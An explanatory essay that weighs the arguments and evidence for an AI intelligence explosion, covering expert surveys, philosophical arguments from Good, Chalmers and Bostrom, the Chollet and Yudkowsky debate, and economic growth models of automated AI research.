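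Another condition had a much larger effect on the experts. They thought acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, though some superforecasters were still much more skeptical. The experts apparently saw a big difference between AI that does long projects well and AI that makes researchers unnecessary. Treating these as the same milestone in a singularity prediction leaves out a step they thought important.

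The pilot study's figures are not directly comparable with those from AI Impacts. The pilot study asked about a less demanding outcome, a threefold speed-up in AI alone rather than a tenfold speed-up in all technology. But its deadline was early, so someone who was sure of an intelligence explosion in 2032 should have given a low probability.

METR and the institute also asked about four extreme events, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts generally took threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. The superforecasters disagreed among themselves about that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention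 to prevent the extreme events. So people who agree that AI progress will accelerate may still disagree about whether a singularity would follow.

There were 18 participants, so one or two different answers could shift a median noticeably. On several questions, the estimates differed by several orders of magnitude. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science. METR calls the results suggestive and says that its experts do not represent AI experts in general.

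### Public statements in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, far more lab staff than Field and colleagues interviewed. The signatories said that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They said it was hard to predict how much this would accelerate progress, but saw "a real risk" that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow development if necessary.

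The letter's language was careful and slightly vague, according to Fortune (2026), which probably made it easier for people with different expectations to sign. An employee who put the chance of rapid acceleration at 10% could sign it as readily as one who put it at 90%. The number of signatures shows that many lab employees take the possibility seriously, but not how many consider it likely or what employees who didn't sign believe.

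A group of researchers and policy specialists published the white paper *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* on September 28, 2026. Alan Chan is the first author, and his co-authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They include both well-known academics and senior lab staff, so the division that Field and colleagues found does not hold at the top of the field. The paper is not entirely independent of the July letter, which Pachocki also signed.

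The authors take an intelligence explosion seriously mainly because of how large the AI research workforce could become. Only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and automation could add the equivalent of millions more, according to the summary published by GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance. The authors also cite reports from the labs. Anthropic, for example, reported that by August 2026 AI was completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Participants in the 2025 interviews did not have such figures.

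Even so, the paper does not predict an explosion. Its conclusion says that there "remains much uncertainty" and that automated AI research "might soon trigger one". The paper argues that governments should prepare because the stakes are so high and there may be no time to act once an explosion has begun. Someone who thought an explosion unlikely could accept this argument.

News reports can lose this distinction. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, first tells Axios readers that, according to the authors, AI that can automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. The article later reports that the authors consider one far from certain, and that limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent it. Anyone who read only the first statement would think that Hinton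 and OpenAI's chief scientist had forecast an intelligence explosion, when they had warned that one was possible.

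## Test the argument from human-level AI to an explosion

The surveys and public warnings don't settle whether human-level AI would lead to an intelligence explosion, but the argument that it would is short enough to check step by step.

### Good's inference

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

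Even if a machine can design better machines than people can, it doesn't immediately follow that it can design one better than itself. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) supplies the missing step. If people built the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine people can build. Since it is a better designer than people are, it can build a machine that exceeds that limit and is therefore better than itself. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and to every later one.

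This establishes at most that there would be a series of ever-better machines, not how large the improvements would be. Suppose people build a machine that is 10% better at design than they are. If each new machine is 10% better than the one before, the 49th is over 100 times as good as people. But if the gains halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on, every machine is still better than the last, yet none is ever more than about 21% better than people.

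The inference also doesn't establish how long each improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. Forty-nine generations would take less than a year if each took a week, but 98 years if each took two years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

Good also started from a machine far more intelligent than any human, whereas AGI only has to match capable people. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers Good's starting point sufficient for an explosion but much higher than necessary. A prediction that starts from AGI needs an argument for how AGI would lead to more capable machines.

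### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers, a philosopher best known for work on consciousness, supplied that argument in a form that shows where an opponent could object:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is, AI more intelligent than any person will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI of that kind, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Each premise is qualified with "absent defeaters", which means unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Superintelligence here means AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers chose these periods to be cautious and thought "within years" would also be reasonable for the later steps. A headline claim that superintelligence will arrive within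 months of AGI needs more support than this argument provides.

One can also accept the argument without expecting AGI soon. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, and he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

The second premise depends on how people first build human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if someone can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at conceiving doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since a better algorithm or longer training tends to give a better system.

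Today's frontier models come from machine learning, so the premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010. In mathematics, systems trained on human work have not stopped at the human level. They have solved problems that everyone who had tried them failed to solve, which weakens the objection that training on human work will hold AI to that level.

For the third premise, one improvement is not enough. Chalmers relies on the *proportionality thesis*, by which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Write *G*(*x*) for the intelligence of a system *x*, and *G*′(*x*) for the intelligence of the best system that *x* could create. The thesis then holds that whenever *a* is more intelligent than *b*,

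*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

If people have an intelligence of 100 and the best machine they can build has 110, that machine is 1.1 times as intelligent as they are. If the thesis holds, the best machine it can build is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best they can build, which puts it at 121 or more. The next reaches at least 133, and after *n* rounds the level is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ. The thesis only has to hold for as many rounds as it takes to reach superintelligence.

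However, whether gains are proportionate depends on the scale. On a logarithmic scale, the levels 100, 110, 121 and 133 become roughly 2, 2.041, 2.083 and 2.124. The machines are the same, but each improvement is now a smaller percentage than the last. Chalmers accepts this and limits the argument to scales that roughly agree with ordinary judgments of intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) questions whether any single scale can rank AI systems and people, because an outstanding system may still fail at obvious tasks.

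Chalmers also gives a version of the argument that doesn't require general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link from that ability to others that people care about. If good programmers write AI that programs even better, programming ability can explode. Scientific ability will also explode only if it improves along with programming. AI's abilities don't all improve together, since GPT-6 Astra is far better at mathematics than at office work. But Chalmers argues that the link can be indirect, because a system that programs brilliantly but is a poor scientist might still be good at building an AI scientist.

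### What counts as a defeater

Chalmers's defeaters include disasters, shortages of resources, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. He considers the last two, which concern what people or AI systems want, the most likely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try it, because a foreign power might then develop advanced AI first. The slowdown measures that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted the US government to support could become a defeater of this kind.

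With this exception, Chalmers's conclusion can be true even if superintelligence never arrives, which makes the argument easier to defend but less useful for forecasting. Shortages are particularly hard to classify. If an AI lacks the computing power to train its successor, people could disagree about whether it lacks the ability or has the ability but can't use it. Chalmers admits that the line is blurry. Someone who counts every practical obstacle as a defeater can keep the argument intact, but can then predict very little from it.

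### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom stated much the same condition as a ratio in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A reading-group post on the relevant chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, gives it as

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. Once AI does the work, optimization power rises as the AI becomes more intelligent. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, much as under the proportionality thesis. If recalcitrance falls, growth can be faster. If recalcitrance rises as fast as optimization power, intelligence grows at a constant rate.

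Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could fall, and argued that going from human-level AI to superintelligence would probably take between minutes and a few years. His evidence included Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If capacity doubles every 18 months under constant effort, each additional unit must be getting easier to add.

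Thorstad (2024) points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the effort was not constant. Keeping up the pace took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Thorstad concludes that recalcitrance was rising, but this depends on whether progress is measured in doublings or in individual transistors. Doubling every two years over that period multiplies capacity by about three million. Since effort rose only 18-fold, the effort needed for each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 150,000, although each doubling became harder. Bostrom's ratio is defined per unit, not per doubling, so the history of hardware fits falling recalcitrance.

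Thorstad's better objection is that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware, the fall in effort per transistor shows little about the effort needed to make AI smarter.

Bostrom also suggested one-off gains, such as letting a new human-level AI read everything on the internet or giving it more hardware. Commenters on *Superintelligence 6* doubted these gains would still be available, because developers would use every easy improvement on the way to human level. They were right about reading, since companies have trained models on much of the internet without waiting for AGI.

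### Chollet's objections

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras and later the ARC tests, published the essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* in 2017. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet held that intelligence is always part of a wider system of body, surroundings and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human company don't acquire language. He compared improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole line to produce more. He also argued that if brainpower were decisive, the people with the highest IQs would be solving the world's major problems. He thought that civilization as a whole would create superhuman AI over a long period, and that a single AI,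 like a single person, would be unable to create something more intelligent than itself.

MIRI replied that a mind needs some experience but doesn't necessarily need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days. MIRI also argued that comparing people reveals little about the limits of intelligence, since all human brains share one basic design. Inferring those limits from human differences would be like concluding that no human could walk on the Moon because even the smartest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

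Go is an unusually favorable example for this reply, because a computer can simulate the game completely and the program could generate all the experience it needed. Parts of AI research are similar, since a computer can run new code and score it without waiting for anything outside. Chollet's objection is stronger against claims that superintelligence would transform medicine or manufacturing at the same speed, because an AI working in those fields would have to wait for patients and factories.

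Chollet's other argument comes from the history of science. Science improves itself by building its own tools, yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, though many more people worked on it. In an interview clip, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*, he says self-improvement is real but doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

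MIRI's reply concedes that recent scientific progress looks roughly linear, but attributes this to human institutions and the need to teach every new scientist from the beginning, whereas software could be copied. It also notes that the world economy, which reinvests its output, has grown exponentially despite many bottlenecks. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments, might still speed up AI progress 50-fold. This figure isn't based on data, but it illustrates how bottlenecks could cancel 95% of the speedup and still let the researchers make a year's progress in about a week.

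Progress can also look slow and steady partly because of how it is measured. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's center for technology policy, uses chess as evidence against Good's argument. The ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for more than 30 years while computing power grew exponentially. But the rating scale is defined so that a 100-point lead gives a player expected odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning, and a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a program would be at designing its successor, which an intelligence explosion depends on.

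### Diminishing returns and the burden of proof

Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he doubts the growth that is supposed to follow. He argues that research is like fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first and then wait longer for each of the rest. US regulators approved over 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Rich countries raised agricultural research spending by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, but growth in yields per acre fell by 15%.

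Scientists now have to learn more before they can contribute, which is one cause of the decline in research productivity, and artificial researchers could cope with this better. Thorstad replies that the main cause is that fewer easy problems remain, which would hold back even better researchers. Even a small loss of productivity in each round of self-improvement would add up over many rounds.

These figures measure how much research each discovery takes, and progress need not slow if the amount of research grows fast enough. Chips kept improving at the same rate for decades because the effort behind them grew. AI that improves itself would keep adding to its own research workforce, so the outcome depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. This can't be determined from the examples of drugs and crops without a growth model.

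Chalmers's own support for the proportionality thesis is thin. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in results, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad makes two good criticisms. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so we can't infer from his case that returns stay high. And some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers, in which case intelligence and design ability don't rise together.

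Thorstad also argues that the burden of proof lies with people who predict an explosion, because growth that accelerates across many orders of magnitude is very rare. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Population growth has slowed instead, so a model's good fit to past acceleration is not enough to show that the acceleration will continue.

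Thorstad set out to refute the claim that growth continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That claim needs more evidence than a modest prediction, such as several years of AI progress in a single year. Thorstad grants that diminishing returns may not be a severe problem for research that goes only a little beyond present knowledge, and that returns can stay constant or rise early in a field's history. A reader can therefore accept his whole argument and still expect a short explosion that ends well before superintelligence.

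Some direct evidence comes from *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026), which describes asking a commercially available AI to train as large a language model as it could. The AI did so from a single request with little detail on how to proceed. When asked to improve the result, it tried and evaluated various changes, with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, partly because an ordinary user gets little computing power. The trial shows that AI can carry out many of the steps in building AI, but not that it can produce something better than itself. Conitzer thinks self-improvement could either stall or accelerate rapidly.

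### Yudkowsky's case for high returns

Yudkowsky asks how much further improvement AI can achieve by using each gain in intelligence to improve itself again. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which *k* is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The speed of AI self-improvement likewise depends on both how much each round of improvement contributes to the next and the delay between rounds.

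| Returns on improving AI | What Yudkowsky describes |
|---|---|
| *k* below 1 ("fizzle") | Each gain buys a smaller one, and AI levels off |
| *k* slightly above 1 ("combustion") | AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, until it doubles in a year or less |
| *k* far above 1, with short delays ("explosion") | One AI system improves itself until it far surpasses people |

Yudkowsky expects the explosion, and his main evidence is human evolution. The fossil record doesn't suggest that natural selection needed ten times as long for each successive improvement to the brain. Selection is also crude and works without foresight, so intelligent designers should do better. And people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger or faster brains. An AI could use its gains directly to get better algorithms and more hardware, so he expects its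 progress to be much steeper than humanity's.

The fossil evidence is weaker than this suggests. Yudkowsky acknowledges that it is hard to quantify and that selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. Stronger selection could have hidden a rise in difficulty, just as extra research effort did for chips. The difficulty of improving a brain through evolution also almost certainly differs from that of improving software through engineering.

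The economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky associates with the "combustion" view, prefers to extrapolate from well-measured past growth. Yudkowsky objects that people who do this each choose a different past. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, Hanson compared AI with the arrival of agriculture, and Thorstad has since chosen drugs, crops and chips. But the objection also applies to Yudkowsky's own choice, human evolution. None of these processes involved researchers who could redesign their own minds, so each is a poor guide to the one feature that would make self-improving AI different.

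Yudkowsky also predicts that a self-improving AI will either get stuck without outside help or break through into rapid growth, with few cases in between. The AI of 2026 doesn't yet provide a test of this prediction, because people still do a good deal of the work of improving it.

### AGI without an explosion, and an explosion without AGI

Yudkowsky's "fizzle" scenario shows how AGI could exist without an explosion. In it, engineers build an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it does less interesting work than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies achieve only slightly more than one, people remain cheaper to employ, and life goes on much as before. Someone who expects this outcome agrees with most AI researchers that AGI is achievable but rejects the singularity.

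An explosion might also begin before AGI exists. Chalmers notes that a system far below human level overall could start one if it were good enough at improving itself, although in 2010 he thought it unclear whether any such system was possible. One commenter on *Superintelligence 6* suggested that it might be, because a program that optimizes algorithms could work on its own source code without understanding the physical world. Such a system could fail to meet the AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) because it could not do a physical task such as folding laundry.

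Even someone who believes that AGI is impossible could therefore predict an explosion in AI research without contradiction. To predict superintelligence as well, they would have to give up that belief, since a superintelligent system would also count as AGI. In practice, an AI may need such broad judgment to choose research projects that it would be close to AGI. But an explosion could still begin before or after the date a survey gives for HLMI.

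## Calculate whether AI that improves AI would speed up

Economists have a standard equation for calculating whether an AI research workforce would grow faster than new improvements get harder to find. A reader can use it to identify the assumptions behind a prediction of accelerating progress.

### The standard growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises the productivity of a whole economy. Ord explains how recent work applies it to AI:

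d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1−β)

In the AI version, *A* is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much research labor a given amount of computing power supplies. If *A* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality. The left side, d*A*/d*t*, is the speed at which *A* is rising. *L* is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for the overall productivity of research. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

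growth rate of *A* = δ · *L*^λ / *A*^β

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only 52%, because some pursue the same ideas and all have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of *A* cuts the growth rate by 29% unless more researchers join.

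With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero makes growth slow down. But if AI does all the research, the workforce grows as AI improves. It then equals *C* · *A*, where *C* is the computing power available to run AI researchers. Putting this in place of *L* gives

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1+λ−β)

Expanding chip production is slow, so these models usually hold *C* constant. The speed of progress is then proportional to *A*^r, where r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the yearly percentage growth of *A* rises. If the two are equal, the percentage stays constant, and if β is larger, it falls.

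Each time *A* doubles, labor has to grow by a factor of 2^(β/λ) to keep *A* growing at the same rate. Doubling *A* also doubles the labor. If λ is larger than β, that is more than enough, and the surplus speeds up the next improvement.

Here *r* always means 1 + λ − β, as in Ord's paper. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) instead uses *r* for λ/β, which it calls the returns to research effort and which is called the returns ratio here. When one of these numbers is above 1, so is the other, but they are rarely equal. If λ is 0.9 and β is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and the returns ratio is 2.25.

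### Three worked cases

Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

| λ | β | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 15% longer | 20 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 15 years |
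| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 29% shorter | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

The last column is the sum of an endless series of shrinking doubling times. In the bottom row these are 12 months, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 and so on. Each is about 0.707 times the one before, so the sum is finite and equals 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. In the middle row it is 12 / (1 − 0.933), or about 179 months. In the top row the doubling times keep getting longer, so efficiency keeps rising but never reaches infinity.

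An r of 1.1 would be hard to notice at first. After five years, efficiency would have doubled almost six times, compared with five times at a constant pace and between four and five times with an r of 0.9. Ordinary variation between model releases could hide these differences for years, even though progress would eventually accelerate without limit with an r of 1.1 and fade with an r of 0.9.

### A larger workforce at the start

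The worked cases began with a 12-month doubling after AI had taken over the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the pace at that point could be much faster. They expect that soon after AI can do all AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more artificial researchers than there are leading human ones.

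A jump of this kind can make progress very fast even when r is below 1. In the slowing case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8. If efficiency doubled every 12 months while people did the research, and AI then multiplies the workforce by 100, progress becomes about 16 times as fast (100^0.6). The next doubling takes 23 days, and each later one takes 15% longer than the one before. Efficiency still doubles almost nine times in the first year, and the doubling time takes more than six years to return to 12 months.

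Almost nine years of progress in one year would count as an intelligence explosion under a common loose definition. So if β is larger than λ, the acceleration would not sustain itself, but progress could still become fast. The example assumes that the new researchers have enough computing power for their experiments, which may be its least realistic part.

### Estimates from chess and other software

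Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but a shortcut lets us estimate their ratio. If efficiency has grown at a constant rate, then *L*^λ and *A*^β must have grown equally fast, since the growth rate depends on one divided by the other. The returns ratio, λ/β, therefore equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the US economy from 1948 to 2014, productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives a ratio of only 0.27.

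Software has higher returns. Erdil and colleagues' most detailed software data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They used 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024 to calculate how much less computing power each version needed to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests Stockfish's developers ran each day. The best fit had a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, for a returns ratio of 0.83.

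Those values give an r of 0.92, so each doubling would take about 6% longer than the last. But the standard error of the ratio was 0.15, so the true value could easily be above the threshold of 1. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing one by the other would have given 2.4 instead. The shortcut assumes steady growth, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when its developers added a neural network.

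For each of four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only a single overall rate of improvement. They combined that rate with deliberately vague starting assumptions about λ and β, and measured research effort by counting the people who wrote papers on the subject.

| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Returns ratio (median) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (optimization under simple constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
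| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

Every median is above 1, but only one interval lies entirely above 1. Counting authors is also a rough way to measure effort, because the number of people working on the leading programs may grow much faster than the number publishing anything on the topic. Using a measure of effort that grows twice as fast would halve the ratio. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect the economy, uses a single figure of 1.25 from this work and allows for about tenfold uncertainty in the parameter that corresponds to β.

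Even an exact ratio would show only whether progress accelerates, not how fast. A λ of 0.6 with a β of 0.5 gives a ratio of 1.2, and so does a λ of 0.9 with a β of 0.75. If the first doubling takes 12 months, progress reaches infinity after 15 years with the first pair and after 10 with the second. Separating λ from β requires data in which effort and progress rise at different times, and such data are rare. In the US productivity data, effort and progress rose so closely together that 67 years of observations were only about as useful as three for separating λ from β.

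### Estimates for AI

Eth and Davidson applied the shortcut to AI itself and concluded that AI software was probably improving faster than the number of researchers was growing, so automated research would accelerate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their range for the returns ratio as 1 to 4. It also lists three other estimates from 2025, two for computer vision (one co-written by Davidson) and one for language models. Their central values run from 1.2 to 1.9, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

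Tadepalli's own estimate, from October 2026, is 1.07, based on two trends. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while the staff of frontier labs has been growing by a factor of about 2.4. As continuous growth rates, these are 92% and 86% a year, and their ratio is 1.07. At that ratio, each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain needed for the improvement to sustain itself.

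The 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, mainly because estimates of efficiency differ between sources. One estimate is based on the falling price of running openly available models, and using it alone would give a ratio of 1.36. Another comes from retraining older designs with and without particular innovations, and it gives a ratio of about 0.1 if only the gains that work equally well at any scale are counted. Choosing the second estimate over the first is enough to change the answer from acceleration to a quick fade.

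Tadepalli combined the uncertainties by drawing 200,000 random sets of inputs from the plausible ranges. AI progress accelerated in 49% of them. The share was 0% in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. For progress to accelerate, AI also had to take over research tasks quickly enough that the remaining human work didn't hold it back. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs.

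The Stockfish result is a reason to be more cautious than the interval suggests. Most estimates for AI divide one growth rate by another. For chess, that method gave 2.4, while a full analysis gave 0.83. Correcting an error of that size would put nearly all of the AI estimates below 1. Nobody has daily data on research effort inside frontier labs, so the full analysis can't be repeated for AI.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the feedback is strong enough today, while people still do much of the work. Their condition is that three numbers multiply to more than 1:

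- The returns ratio. They take it to be 1, because efficiency and the inputs to research, including computing power, have each been roughly tripling every year.
- The increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks.
- The number of index points that AI gains from more efficient software, which they estimate at 6.5 for each unit of growth on a natural-log scale.

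Since 1 × 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1, each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, which is too little. An increase of 15% a point would have made them roughly ten times as productive.

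Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that progress was not yet accelerating by itself. But they think the gain per point has been rising, which an average over more than a year hides. Their result is also compatible with Eth and Davidson's, which is about what would happen once AI did all the research.

A loop too weak to cause an acceleration alone can still contribute to one. In 2026 Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out how to combine several loops, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their method. For example, better AI raises revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better. Under simple assumptions the strengths of these loops add up. If the software loop had a strength of 0.7 and two economic loops 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1, enough for acceleration. But the economic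 loops would be slower, so an acceleration that depended on them could take much longer to build up.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that when companies share improvements, AI research as a whole can accelerate even if no single company could accelerate alone.

### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the standard model, any r above 1 leads to infinity on a definite date. On a graph, the curve steepens toward a vertical line at that date, called a vertical asymptote, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord shows that acceleration leads to an asymptote in this model because the equation uses a fixed power of *A*. Other equations produce growth that is faster than any exponential but has no asymptote.

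In one of them, d*A*/d*t* is proportional to *A* · log *A*. This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of that number. If *A* starts at 2 and reaches 4 after a year, it is 16 after two years, 256 after three, 65,536 after four and more than four billion after five. Each year's figure is the square of the previous year's, but *A* is still finite on every date.

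Kurzweil preferred this equation for the same reason. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, he doubted that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". He thought long-run data already showed growth of the finite kind. Anyone who cites his curves as evidence for a mathematical singularity is therefore using them to support a conclusion he considered unlikely.

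This equation is a special case, and Ord notes that a little duplicated effort or a gradual shortage of ideas would change the outcome. AI also improves in steps, which is a more general reason to doubt an asymptote.

### Generation time

The standard equation treats improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next one. In reality a lab has to design, train and deploy a new system before that system can help with its successor. The time for one trip round this loop is the generation time. Ord proves that, when improvement comes in steps, *A* reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if two conditions both hold:

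- The generation times shrink fast enough for their sum to be finite.
- The gains are large enough that *A* would eventually pass every level if the loop ran forever.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a simple example in 1985. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI running on those computers takes over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the AI works twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, and both of Ord's conditions hold.

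But the tenth doubling would have to take less than a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. If some part of the work can't be done that fast, the generation time has a minimum and there is no asymptote. The table shows the number of completed doublings for different minimums.

| Shortest possible generation | Speed after 4 years | Speed after 5 years | Eventual pace of improvement |
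|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | Infinite | – | – |
| 1 month | 64 times the original | 262,144 times | 24 times the original pace |
| 6 months | 16 times | 64 times | 4 times the original pace |
| 2 years (no speed-up) | 4 times | 4 times | Unchanged |

If each generation takes any minimum time above zero, only finitely many generations fit into a finite time, and each adds a finite amount. Growth in this example then settles into an ordinary exponential. So does growth in the fastest of the three worked cases, which reached infinity after 3.4 years without a minimum. If each generation doubles efficiency but takes at least three months, efficiency has doubled only seven times by that date.

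The length of the minimum generation time matters far more in practice than the loss of the asymptote. A one-month minimum still produces overwhelming change in the fifth year, while a six-month minimum produces rapid but more familiar progress. Anyone who predicts an explosion should therefore say how short a generation could become and why. Designing better instructions and tools for an existing model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a new way to make chips can take decades. Ord expects the quickest of these loops to run out of improvements soon if the slower ones don't keep up.

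Infinitely many generations of computers can fit into a finite time only if the generations shorten quickly enough. Moravec found that Solomonoff's result doesn't require speed to double with every generation. It also holds if the second generation is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times. If the first generation takes two years, the total is then 2 × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …), or about 3.3 years. But if the second is only twice as fast as the first, the third three times and the fourth four times, the total is 2 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …), which grows without limit. A thousand generations would take about 15 years and a million about 29.

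Whether there is an asymptote depends on the generation times and hardly at all on the size of each gain. Adding the same small amount to *A* each generation produces an asymptote if the generation times add up to a finite total, while even very large gains don't produce one if the total is infinite.

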